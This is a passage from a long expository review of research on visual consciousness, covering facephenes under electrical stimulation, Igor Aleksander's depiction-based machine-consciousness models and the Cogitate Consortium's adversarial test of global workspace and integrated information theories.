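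The first experiment supports the model's ranking of sites and images, and the second supports its ability to find ones that work, but neither supports both. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they had no time to stimulate randomly selected sites with randomly selected images, so the study cannot rule out that the shift in the second experiment would have occurred without the model. The study is stronger evidence that the method is feasible than that it is reliable.

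Even a large, repeatable shift would not show what the monkey experienced. The current may have made the picture look different, perhaps rounder or more like a face. Alternatively, it may have disturbed the monkey's memory of the picture during the grey screen, or biased the comparison, without changing how anything looked.

### What people report

People can describe what they see when a current passes through their visual cortex. Researchers usually study this in patients whose surgeons have implanted electrodes to find the source of epileptic seizures. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, studied a patient with electrodes along the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. Several neighbouring electrodes in the fusiform face area recorded strong responses to faces, and a nearby site responded preferentially to colour.

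When the researchers stimulated the face area, the patient saw a face on whatever object he was looking at. They called this a "facephene", after phosphenes, the spots of light people see when a current stimulates early visual cortex. Stimulating the colour sites produced "rainbows". He reported that the objects otherwise stayed the same.

Discover's *Facephenes* quotes the patient's descriptions, which are less definite than the word "face" suggests. When he looked at a box, he saw two eyes and a mouth for about a second, and then just the box. He saw a sideways face on an orange football and compared it to "some sort of cartoon character". When he looked at one of the experimenters, the man's face turned into that of an anime character. It is unclear from the transcript whether the football itself seemed to have a face or a separate face seemed to lie over it, though Schalk and colleagues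 describe the faces as superimposed.

The same current produced a face on a box and on a ball, so the image entering the eye cannot explain the face. In a waking patient with a working visual system, stimulating this region was enough to add a face to what he saw. But electrical pulses also excite fibres that lead to other areas, so the experience may have depended on activity there. The patient was already conscious of the ball, so the experiment bears only on specific consciousness.

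Schalk and colleagues studied only one patient, and other patients have reported different effects. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues found that stimulating the face area distorted the faces a patient was looking at but did not make the patient see faces on other objects. According to Discover, however, Parvizi's team had not systematically tested other objects. Results can also depend on how reports are scored. *Multi-modal Mapping of the Face Selective Ventral Temporal Cortex* counted a region as face-specific if patients reported consistent changes in faces that did not occur when they looked at objects. Under a strict reading of this rule, a region would not qualify if stimulating it made a patient see a face on a football.

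Stimulating some face-selective sites seems to have no effect on experience. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, recorded from 357 sites in eight patients and found 48 that responded selectively to human faces. Only stimulation towards the back of the fusiform gyrus appeared to change how faces looked. A model could therefore predict a site's responses to faces perfectly without indicating whether stimulating that site would change what the person sees.

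Stimulation can also take away an ability or prolong an experience. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes a patient who could not tell unfamiliar faces apart while a current passed through a face-selective region further back. Another patient kept seeing the identity of an earlier face after it should have disappeared.

*Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* reports a similar result for motion in the dorsal stream. Two of the three patients saw vivid movement when a current passed through electrodes over V5 and its neighbours. Patients generally did not know when the current was on, and the researchers included sham trials, so suggestion is an unlikely explanation. Each person's illusion kept the same character when the researchers changed the strength or duration of the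 current.

Stimulation does not usually have such clear effects. According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, it is generally harder to evoke any sensation from extrastriate areas than from V1, at least with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Some patients report faces or remembered scenes, while others report only spots of light or colour. The review suggests that later areas may rely on complex patterns of activity that are hard to produce with a current at a single point.

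### Simulated facephenes

Mehrer and colleagues tried to reproduce the facephenes in their network. They applied simulated current to its face-selective patches while it processed other pictures, then used the image generator to turn the altered activity back into a picture. In one example a cat's tail became a second face, and in another a bear's face grew larger. Both examples used a simulated current of 1,000 microamperes, twenty times the current used in the monkeys. Stimulating sites with little preference for faces did not reliably produce such changes.

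The pictures resemble the patient's descriptions and may help researchers predict which sites would produce a face. However, the evidence that the patient saw a face is his own report, whereas the researchers made the second face on the cat from the network's activity. Decoding a face from a set of numbers shows that the numbers contain information about a face, as do the numbers in a photograph stored on a computer. When people use a model to guide stimulation of a monkey or a patient, any resulting experience belongs to the living brain, and the model only helps them decide where to apply the current.

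### Visual prostheses

The practical aim of much of this work is to restore some sight to blind people. A visual prosthesis uses a camera, a program that turns the picture into a pattern of stimulation, and electrodes that deliver it. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020) tested switching the electrodes on one after another to trace a shape across the cortex, like drawing a letter on someone's palm. Both sighted and blind participants could recognise letters this way. Designers of cortical prostheses had long assumed that the phosphenes (perceived spots of light) from many electrodes would combine into shapes, like pixels on a screen.

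Letters are much simpler than a face or a street. Mehrer and colleagues argue that stimulating early visual cortex cannot produce images much more complex than letters, because its neurons respond to small, simple features and surgeons can implant only so many electrodes. A few electrodes in IT might evoke a whole object, but the map of the visual field is a much less useful guide to where to stimulate there, so a model would have to help choose the sites. Other engineers are working on the software that processes a picture before it reaches the electrodes. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Brain Signal Generation for Visual Prosthesis with CLIP Guided Multimodal Diffusion Models*, trained a network to generate the brain signals that a picture would evoke, as measured from outside the head, but did not stimulate anyone's brain.

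A prosthesis in IT would have to do more than these experiments did. The macaques chose between two pictures they could see, and the patient saw faces on objects that were already visible to him, so the rest of the visual system was receiving normal signals from the eyes. It is less certain that stimulating the extrastriate cortex would produce any visual experience in a person whose V1 is damaged. Researchers have studied this question using magnetic stimulation in people with blindsight.

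## Igor Aleksander's models of visual awareness

Igor Aleksander, an electrical engineer at Imperial College London, wanted to find out what a machine would need to be conscious, whereas most of the modellers discussed so far wanted to predict or control neurons. In 2000 he and his colleague Barry Dunmall published a theory of visual consciousness based on neurons, some of them extrastriate, whose responses depend on where the eyes are pointing. The theory extended Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels's 1998 hypothesis that different parts of the visual cortex produce separate conscious experiences at slightly different times.

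### Colour before motion

The main evidence came from an experiment by Zeki and Konstantinos Moutoussis. Volunteers watched a pattern that kept alternating between red and green and between moving up and moving down, and reported which colour went with which direction. Moutoussis (2012) explains in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* that if people perceive motion later than colour by a time *dt*, the colour on the screen at time *t* will seem to go with the motion that was there at *t* − *dt*.

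Suppose the pattern is red for half a second, moving up for the first 250 milliseconds and down for the rest, so that red is paired with each direction for the same amount of time. If people perceive motion 100 milliseconds later than colour, the reversal will seem to come 100 milliseconds late. They will see red with upward motion for 350 milliseconds and with downward motion for only 150, so most will say that the red pattern moves up.

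The volunteers' answers implied a delay of about 100 milliseconds between perceiving colour and perceiving motion, or 80 by Zeki's later figure. The tilt of lines fell between the two. The result was the same when the colour and the motion belonged to different objects. *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* describes one such arrangement, in which the colour changes on one half of the screen and the direction of motion changes on the other.

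A separate study tested whether the delay came only from how people answer matching questions. After someone watches a rotating pattern for a while, a still pattern seems to rotate the other way, and this illusion can depend on colour. Volunteers watched a pattern that changed both colour and direction, but they didn't have to match the two. The illusion they saw afterwards fitted the pairings of colour and direction that a delay in perceiving motion would produce.

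Researchers still disagree about the cause. One study found that people react faster to a change of colour than to a change of motion, but another found no difference. People can also often judge correctly which of two changes came first. Nishida and Johnston proposed that the brain marks when events happen separately from perceiving them, and mismatches the markers because a reversal of motion is a more complex event than a change of colour. As evidence, they showed that the error went the other way when they paired sudden jumps in position with gradual colour changes. Moutoussis objects that this task involved no perception of motion. He has a stake in the original result, but he reports that most rival explanations also include some difference in perception times.

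Zeki and Bartels went much further. They proposed that activity in the colour system is enough for an experience of colour, without any interaction with the motion system, and that the brain then combines experiences that are already conscious. They called these separate experiences micro-consciousnesses. The delay alone does not support this, because colour signals might be the first to reach some later stage on which all conscious sight depends. Moutoussis himself notes that nobody yet knows where or how a conscious percept arises. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* objects more specifically that people can see a diffuse colour without a form, but never consciously see a form without some colour or brightness filling it, even if it is the wrong one. If so, consciously seeing form depends on more than the system that processes form.

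### Neurons that depend on gaze

People's eyes jump several times a second, and each jump moves the image of the whole scene across the retina. If colour, form and motion arise in separate areas, something has to keep them attached to the same places in a world that seems to stay still. Aleksander and Dunmall looked for an answer in recordings from V3A, an extrastriate area next to V3. Galletti and Battaglini (1989), in *Gaze-dependent visual neurons in area V3A of monkey prestriate cortex*, had found neurons there that combine the position of an image on the retina with the position of the eye in its socket. Together these give the direction of an object from the head:

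direction from the head = direction of gaze + position on the retina

If the red ball lies 15 degrees to the right of straight ahead and the eyes point straight ahead, its image falls 15 degrees from the centre of gaze. If the eyes then turn 10 degrees to the right, the image falls only 5 degrees from the centre, but adding the two angles still gives the ball's direction, 15 degrees. Battaglini suggested that such neurons might help to build an "objective map" of the surroundings that stays stable when the eyes move.

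Aleksander and Dunmall used the term "depiction" for activity that represents parts of the world together with where they are. Signals from the eye muscles act as an index that determines which neurons a piece of visual information affects. Such an index would suit a brain with separate areas for colour and motion, because a ball's red colour and its movement could both carry the label "15 degrees right" even if they became conscious at different times. Aleksander's tutorial slides, *Models Consciousness* (2004), list 13 studies of related effects, in areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to the parietal cortex. The theory therefore draws on the extrastriate cortex but is not confined to it.

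The brain could use such an index only if it updated quickly enough, because the eyes usually rest for only a fifth to a third of a second between jumps. *Neural Network Evidence for the Coupling of Presaccadic Visual Remapping* cites recordings from LIP, a parietal area, in which the effect of gaze on visual responses took about 150 milliseconds to catch up with the eye. An index that slow would put new information in the old place for much of each pause. But Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2016), in *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*, recorded from four areas of the macaque dorsal visual cortex and found a fast, accurate signal of eye position, as well as signals that ran ahead of the eye or lagged behind it.

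It was also unclear in 2000 whether gaze-dependent neurons contain a usable map of space. According to *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, earlier studies had generally shown only that single neurons had suitable properties, and had not tried to recover a map from many neurons together.

### Neurons that look up their answers

Aleksander's group built its models with the Neural Representation Modeller, a program that Dunmall designed as a kind of construction kit for brain regions. It developed from an earlier system called Magnus. In Times Higher Education, Aleksander described using Magnus to model a visual "awareness area" with supporting areas for colour and shape. This differs from Zeki and Bartels's proposal that the colour area needs no separate area to make its activity conscious.

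The units in these programs have no connection strengths to adjust. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, explains that each one contains a table of input patterns and the output that goes with each. For a new pattern, the unit gives the output of the most similar pattern in its table. Similarity here means Hamming distance, the number of places in which two patterns differ. Suppose a unit has stored

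1110 → 1

0001 → 0

and then receives 1100. This differs from the first pattern in one place and from the second in three, so the unit outputs 1. The pattern 1000 differs from each in two places, and the unit chooses its output at random. The group connected many such units into recurrent networks.

### From a glimpse to a surrounding scene

In Aleksander and Morton (2007), in *Axiomatic Consciousness Theory For Visual Phenomenology In Artificial Intelligence*, the aim is to explain how a system that takes in only a small patch at a time could represent a large space around itself. Aleksander and Helen Morton distinguish four levels of visual representation by the movement that each one requires:

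- The foveal view is what the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, takes in at one moment.
- The eyefield is everything a person can see by moving the eyes while keeping the head still.
- The frontal view adds what a person can see by turning the head and upper body.
- The space around a person includes what they would have to turn round or walk to see.

A perceptual module builds the eyefield. When the eyes jump from the ball to a fence on its right, the signal that moves them also selects which part of the module the new foveal view affects, so the fence appears to the right of the ball. The earlier view fades slowly enough for both views to be present at once. In the paper's example, nine foveal views in a three-by-three grid make up one eyefield.

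The same method could, in principle, combine many eyefields into one huge picture. Aleksander and Morton rejected this because it would need an implausible amount of neural tissue and because the picture would have no point of view, whereas people feel they are at the centre of the space around them. They instead proposed a separate memory module that stores individual eyefields and the head movements that lead from one to another.

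The memory learns by a transition rule. If *E* is an eyefield and *A* is the head movement that accompanies it, the rule is

[input (*E*₂, *A*₂), current state (*E*₁, *A*₁)] → next state (*E*₂, *A*₂)

The network's next state is a copy of its input, which Aleksander and Morton call iconic transfer. A recurrent network could instead learn to follow an input with any other state, including an arbitrary code. Because this one copies its inputs, its memory holds pictures. It also holds their order, since what each unit stores includes the previous state.

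If the eyes close, the input no longer matches anything in the tables, but the current state still does. The closest stored pattern then leads to a view that once followed it, and the network can continue from view to view without any input. If the eyes stay open but the head stops moving, the picture persists while the movement signal becomes blank. Several stored patterns, each with a different head movement, may then match equally well, and the network picks one at random. It can therefore recall neighbouring parts of the lawn while looking at one part.

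Aleksander and Morton extend the idea to a person turning around. The person builds one set of linked eyefields while facing north and another while facing south, and the memory stores the body movement that leads from the first set to the second. Because the memory can run independently of perception, it could represent what is behind the person while the perceptual module represents what is in front.

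### A row of letters

They tested only a small part of this in a simulation. The simulated world was a row of letters, each standing for a foveal view. Each group of three neighbouring letters stood for an eyefield, which could move one letter at a time. During training, the eyefield moved from the centre of the row to one end and back, then to the other end and back.

Suppose the row is ABCDEFG. The possible views are ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF and EFG, and training begins at CDE. When the window moves right, the network receives DEF while its state is still CDE, and stores DEF as the state that follows. After training, Aleksander and Morton started the network in a meaningless random state and gave it no view of the row. It settled into one of the views it had learned and then moved between them. They had not taught it any particular sequence of moves, so it chose moves at random. A run might go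 like this:

| Imagined view | Imagined move | Next view |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | right | DEF |
| DEF | left | CDE |
| CDE | left | BCD |
| BCD | left | ABC |
| ABC | left | ABC |

In the last row the move is impossible, because the window is already at the left end, and the network stays where it is.

The simulation shows that the transition rule can store a layout and replay it consistently. It does not test the idea that came from V3A, because it has no perceptual module. Aleksander and Morton fed the three-letter views directly into the memory, so no eye-movement signal was needed to position the letters. In the ABCDEFG example, a table with ten entries, one for each combination of five views and two moves, would produce the same behaviour. They also did not compare the network's activity with recorded neurons, so it has no score like those other researchers have reported for models of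 V4, V5 and IT. They wrote that apart from the toy simulation, their paper was "purely a feasibility study".

### The five axioms

Depiction belongs to the first of five axioms that Aleksander and Dunmall published in 2003. Each axiom describes a feature that people notice in their own experience, and the researchers look for a mechanism that could support it. Aleksander acknowledged that psychologists shun introspection but thought it was an acceptable source of designs.

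| Axiom | What a person might say | Proposed mechanism | Connection with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | I am in the middle of a world outside me | Movement signals index sensory activity | Direct: it places what the eyes take in |
| Imagination | I can recall that world and invent others | Feedback sustains or recreates depictions | Visual when the person imagines a scene |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Signals select what to sense or imagine next | Direct: it guides the eyes, as the superior colliculus does |
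| Planning | I imagine future events and choose what to do | Depictions form chains through learning | Indirect: the imagined events may be visual |
| Emotion | My feelings affect my decisions, and my decisions affect them | A separate module evaluates imagined outcomes | None in particular |

Presence is called perception or depiction in some publications, and planning is sometimes called volition. The 2007 paper leaves out planning and emotion and covers the three axioms most closely connected with vision.

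The group had covered different axioms in different models. Its 1998 work on imagining colour and shape involved the first two, and a year later a model that recognised faces through a series of eye movements added attention. A mobile robot represented its surroundings from its own position, recalled things it was not attending to and looked for a colour of interest. It could also decide what it wanted and get it, which Aleksander counted as half of the planning axiom.

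In his 2004 slides, Aleksander suggested that the five axioms may be necessary for consciousness, but that a sufficient set might be very large and depend on the investigator. Introspection alone cannot establish that the axioms are necessary, because people differ in what they find when they examine their own experience. For example, people with aphantasia report having no visual imagery, although they see normally.

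### Whether a depiction is experienced

Aleksander wrote in *Conscious Machines?*, a summary of his talk at a 2001 meeting, that "certainly no machine built to date could be described as being conscious." But he argued that a conscious machine could be built on the same principles as the brain. In his view, when people describe their sensations, they are describing neural activity that represents a world "out there", and he saw no real barrier to machines having such activity.

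The obvious objection is that a picture-like state need not be an experience. A phone taking a panorama can use its motion sensors to place each new image beside the earlier ones, much as the perceptual module places foveal views, but few people would say the phone sees the panorama. Aleksander and Morton would not count the phone's picture as a depiction, because they require units that take part in a continuing process, and the pixels of a stored image do not. But the objection also applies to their networks, because someone can accept that a network holds, updates and replays a detailed picture and still ask whether it experiences anything.

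Aleksander considered this objection by imagining a robot that has all the right mechanisms but remains an unconscious "zombie" because it lacks some ingredient X. He replied that the builder will try to show that X is unnecessary, while the critic must prove that it is necessary, which no critic had done. This is a fair demand on anyone who insists that machines can never be conscious, but a critic who only doubts that a particular machine is conscious has less to prove. Aleksander himself thought that the five axioms may not be sufficient, so something could be missing. In *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander (2007) recalls that the 21 participants at the 2001 meeting agreed that no known law of nature rules out subjective feelings in artefacts, but this could be true even if no existing design has them.

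A further difficulty is that some of the neural activity that uses movement signals to place events in the world is unconscious, as Aleksander accepted. Indexing by eye position therefore can't be what makes activity conscious, and he would need to say what else distinguishes the conscious cases. As evidence that a mechanism can explain sensation, he also cited a model of the visual cortex that predicts the geometric patterns people see after taking certain drugs, but that model bears only on specific consciousness.

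Part of the disagreement is about what "phenomenal" means. Aleksander and Morton (2009) write in *Phenomenal Weightless Machines* that a network's states have a "phenomenal character" if they reflect the features of a sensory reality and allow the system to store aspects of sensory experience and use them later. A network can meet the first requirement by having the right kind of representation, which leaves open whether its states are phenomenal in Block's sense. The group displayed its networks' depictions on screens, which let researchers see what a network represented but not whether the network experienced it.

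Aleksander responded to the charge that such work leaves experience unexplained by arguing that researchers can describe sensations as states of a "virtual machine". A calculator on a computer screen does the same sums as a pocket calculator with different physical parts, and he suggested that sensations might likewise not depend on a particular material. But Gamez points out that a program can model the price of gold without containing any gold, so the comparison works only if having a sensation is like doing a sum.

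For his doctoral thesis, Gamez (2008) built a network that controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot and "imagined" the consequences of looking in different directions. He used the theories of Aleksander, Giulio Tononi and Thomas Metzinger to predict which conscious states the network might have. Such predictions make the theories more precise, but they can't be checked because there is no independent way to detect experience in the network.

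According to his Imperial College London profile page, *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander, FREng*, Aleksander's current work includes criticism of most claims to machine consciousness for relying on algorithms that do not explain the mechanisms of consciousness. The page contrasts these algorithms with networks whose activity changes and develops over time, as in the brain. But his group simulated its networks on ordinary computers, so an algorithm produced their activity too. To defend the contrast, he would have to explain why the simulated network's organisation matters when the computer running it is just following instructions.

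The theory would be easier to test in people, who can say what they saw. Researchers could show a person a faint stimulus many times and record gaze-dependent activity when the person notices the stimulus and when they miss it. If the activity encoded the stimulus's location correctly in both cases, a depiction of the stimulus would not be enough for seeing it consciously.

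## The experiment that set theories of visual consciousness against each other

Five theories closely relevant to vision differ on what visual activity needs, beyond encoding a stimulus, to become conscious. Even if a model of the extrastriate cortex predicted every neuron's response to the red ball, each theory would imply that the model still lacked different things.

### What each theory adds

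The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that conscious vision requires feedback within the visual cortex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he divides normal vision into four stages. When a person looks at a ball, signals first travel forward through the visual areas. In the second stage, they reach areas where they can influence action. In the third, signals return to earlier visual areas, and Lamme holds that the person now sees the ball. In the fourth, the activity spreads through much of the brain and the person can say "ball".

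On this view, people can experience more than they can report. Lamme cites experiments like George Sperling's, in which people saw twelve letters for a fraction of a second and could name only three or four, though they said they had seen more. But to say this, they must have had some access to the other letters, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate experience from access.

Existing models come closer to meeting Lamme's condition than those of the other theories. CORnet is recurrent, and predictive-coding networks send signals from higher layers to lower ones. But the condition may be too easy to meet. The two units in the fence example also exchange signals, and it would be odd to say that they see the fence. Lamme could reply that recurrence counts only in a rich visual system, but then he would have to say how rich the system must be.

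The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposes that middle-level visual representations become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory, the short-term store that people use to keep a phone number in mind. These representations, found in areas between V1 and late IT, roughly match what a person sees, which is a whole ball in a particular place and from a particular side. V1 neurons respond to fragments of the ball's edge, and late IT neurons respond in much the same way wherever the ball is. The middle layers of a deep network could supply the representations, but a model of the extrastriate cortex alone would lack attention and working memory. Programs can have something like both, but Prinz also ties attention to a particular rhythm of neural firing, so he might not accept a software version.

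Bernard Baars's global workspace theory says that the brain must broadcast information widely for it to become conscious. In the version developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, neurons with long fibres link the systems for perception, memory, attention, evaluation and movement. Information becomes conscious when these neurons take it up and keep it active through loops between the systems. Dehaene calls the sudden onset of this activity ignition. If the ball appears too briefly, it may leave a trace in the visual cortex that no other system can use. If it rolls past someone deep in conversation, other systems could use the trace but don't.

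A model of the extrastriate cortex would supply only one of the contributors to the workspace and would lack the long-range loops. Engineers could in principle add the missing parts. In a commentary on research by the AI company Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe their earlier answer to whether machines can be conscious as "purely computational".

According to higher-order theories, a visual state is conscious only if the person also represents being in that state. A network that labels a picture "ball" represents the ball but not its own seeing of the ball. Many supporters expect this second representation to depend on the prefrontal cortex. Some versions allow a person to have a visual experience without any activity in the visual system, as long as the person represents having one. If so, a perfect model of the extrastriate cortex would copy something that conscious vision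 doesn't require. Some patients reportedly still saw consciously after surgeons removed their prefrontal cortex. This counts against these theories, but critics doubt that the surgeons removed all of it.

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, is about how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever task the system performs. Its measure, Φ (phi), is above zero only if the whole carries more information than its parts do separately. A simplified version of the measure shows the idea. Take two units, each of which can be on or off. If each unit copies its own last state, its present state gives 1 bit of information about its past. The pair gives 2 bits, which is no more than the units give separately:

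Φ = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0

If each unit copies the other's last state, neither unit's present state says anything about its own past, but together they still reveal the past of the pair:

Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

The theory attributes some consciousness to any system with the right kind of integration, and critics object that this includes very simple devices. A recurrent model of the extrastriate cortex has loops in its equations, but the theory applies to the physical machine that runs them. The circuits of an ordinary computer are organised quite differently from those loops. The theory would also treat a physical recurrent network differently from its unrolled equivalent. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes a recent article in which Tononi, Anil Seth and Ned Block consider silicon-based AI unlikely to be or become conscious.

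### Predictions agreed in advance

Researchers have mostly tested these theories separately. Mudrik (2025) cites an analysis in which a study's methods predicted which theory it would support, whatever its results. To avoid this problem, supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals commit themselves to predictions before anyone collects the data. Dehaene took part for the workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch for integrated information theory. Both sides endorsed the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. The whole group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature*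 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

The mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so the two sides agreed to test each theory's predictions about where and when the relevant brain activity occurs. Supporters of integrated information theory expect it mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, which includes the extrastriate areas. Supporters of the workspace theory consider the prefrontal cortex essential.

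| | Integrated information | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Where signals reveal what the person sees | The back of the cortex; adding prefrontal signals doesn't help | The prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the person sees the picture | A burst 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and another after it disappears |
| Which areas synchronise | Face and object areas with V1 and V2, throughout | Face and object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

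The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people, using three methods. Functional MRI (120 people) locates activity well but tracks it slowly. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, which gives precise timing but blurs location. Electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy gave precise timing and location, but only where surgeons had placed them. The researchers used about a third of the usable MRI and MEG data to settle their methods, so the main results come from 73 people for MRI and 65 for MEG.

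All the participants watched faces, objects, letters and invented letters appear one at a time in the centre of a screen, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 examples, which could face left, right or forwards. Before each block, participants learned two targets, and they had to respond when either appeared. In some blocks, the targets were a face and an object, so participants had to check every face and object but could ignore the letters and invented letters. In other blocks, the targets were a letter and an invented letter. The researchers could therefore compare brain activity for the same kind of picture when it was relevant to the task and when it wasn't. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant pictures too.

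### What the recordings showed

To find out where the brain held information about the pictures, the researchers trained classifiers to tell faces from objects using brain activity recorded when both were irrelevant to the task, then tested them on activity recorded when both were relevant. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With electrodes at the back of the cortex, the classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate for about as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal electrodes, they reached about 70 per cent, and only between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. With MRI scans, they were about 75 per cent accurate in visual areas, including the extrastriate cortex, and about 60 per cent accurate in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

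The task never depended on which way a face pointed. When the researchers averaged small groups of trials, they could decode the direction from electrodes at the back of the cortex with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They could not decode it from prefrontal electrodes, and the data were five to nine times as likely if these electrodes carried no information about direction as if they did. MEG gave 35 per cent accuracy for the prefrontal cortex, but that signal may have leaked from areas further back. People clearly saw which way each face pointed, so this result is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything that is conscious.

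Adding prefrontal signals to those from the back of the cortex did not make the classifiers more accurate, which is what integrated information theory predicted. The result is also compatible with workspace theory, because broadcasting information does not create more of it.

Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Twelve responded to every category and were mostly in early visual areas. The other thirteen responded most strongly to one category, usually faces, and were further along the ventral stream. Although few individual electrodes behaved as predicted, the pattern of activity across all the posterior electrodes distinguished faces from objects throughout pictures shown for 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory therefore met the agreed standard for this prediction. But information about the direction a face was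 turned was weak and faded after half a second, even though the face stayed on the screen.

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the two bursts that workspace theory predicted, one after a picture appeared and one after it disappeared. More than a hundred responded when the picture appeared, but none responded in the predicted way when it disappeared. Ten electrodes in the visual cortex did record the predicted pattern, so the method could detect it. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but each came about 0.15 seconds after the picture appeared or disappeared, earlier than predicted. The missing second burst is surprising because a person's experience clearly changes when a blank screen replaces a face, so the workspace should have responded.

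The third prediction was about synchrony. Brain signals rise and fall in cycles, and two areas are synchronised if one lags behind the other by a similar part of a cycle in every trial. If θ is the lag in a trial, measured as an angle, the score is the average of

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

over every pair of trials *i* and *j*. Lags of 40, 50 and 60 degrees give a score of 0.97, while lags that vary at random give a score near 0 over many trials.

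Both theories failed this test. In the electrode data, face and object areas synchronised with V1 and V2 for less than 0.75 seconds, and only in rhythms of 2 to 25 cycles per second. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony in faster rhythms. The electrodes showed no synchrony between these areas and the prefrontal cortex in the period workspace theory specified. A second measure, which compares changes in signal strength, did show brief links with the prefrontal cortex in that period. This supports workspace theory, but less strongly than success on the measure both sides had chosen beforehand would have.

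Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most substantial challenge to workspace theory. Lamme's feedback theory also predicts that visual areas hold the content of experience, so finding that content there does not favour integrated information theory over Lamme's. Workspace theory has difficulty explaining why information about a face's direction was missing from the prefrontal cortex. So do some higher-order theories, in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but not those in which it only makes content elsewhere conscious.

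### How each side replied

Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the recordings had not confirmed lasting synchrony but thought the electrodes might have missed it. This doubt is reasonable, because only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The supporters also suggested that the synchrony might occur in slower rhythms, but that would mean changing the prediction after seeing the result. They objected as well that the analysis had included electrodes without lasting activity. The neutral researchers had relaxed the selection rule because there were so few electrodes, but they found similar results when they used only electrodes that responded to the pictures.

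The same supporters concluded from the other two results that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The experiment cannot show this, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and no one silenced it to see whether the experience remained.

A reply from the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counts the first burst of prefrontal activity as a success because it occurred even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. The reply gives the predicted period as 200 to 800 milliseconds, much wider than the 300 to 500 the two sides had agreed on. Its better argument is that workspace theory is mainly about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which the experiment could not test because every picture was clearly visible. The results therefore bear more on specific than on generic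 consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues had deliberately chosen clearly visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on weak signals.

Other critics thought the experiment gave integrated information theory too much credit. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau and others argued in an open letter that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". But Ferrante and colleagues themselves acknowledge that supporters of either theory could respond to unfavorable results by changing the brain areas involved and keeping the mathematical or computational core.

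### Follow-up studies

The consortium planned a second experiment, in which pictures appear in the background of a video game and players notice some but miss others. This would let researchers compare seen and unseen pictures, which the first experiment did not. The Cogitate Consortium's *Publications* page lists open datasets from all three recording methods in the first experiment, but no brain results from the second. A related project will test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from many single neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, describe the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

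Other recordings from inside the skull show a similar division between the back and front of the brain. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, finds that activity in ventral temporal areas generally lasts as long as a clearly visible stimulus, while frontal activity is usually brief and comes after the stimulus appears. The review suggests that the areas at the back represent what a person sees and that the frontal cortex may briefly help to select it. If so, a model of the extrastriate cortex would include most of the content of visual experience, but not the process that selects it.

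Brain damage provides more direct evidence that the frontal cortex contributes. Some pictures can be seen in two ways, and a person who keeps looking switches between them. *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching* (2026) reports that people with stroke damage low in the frontal lobe switched less often, even after the researchers allowed for effects of reporting. The damaged area therefore seems to help update what people see, but it doesn't seem necessary for seeing, because these patients still saw the pictures both ways.

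Both theories' predictions about duration depend on the assumption that someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds experiences it for all of that time. Two members of the consortium, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, question this assumption in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026). They argue that the idea of a continuous "stream" of consciousness has helped bring the field to an impasse. If experience is patchier, activity that lasts exactly as long as the picture might reflect the stimulus rather than the experience. It would also be harder to say what either theory should predict, because people would need to report when they were having an experience, and reporting it could change it.

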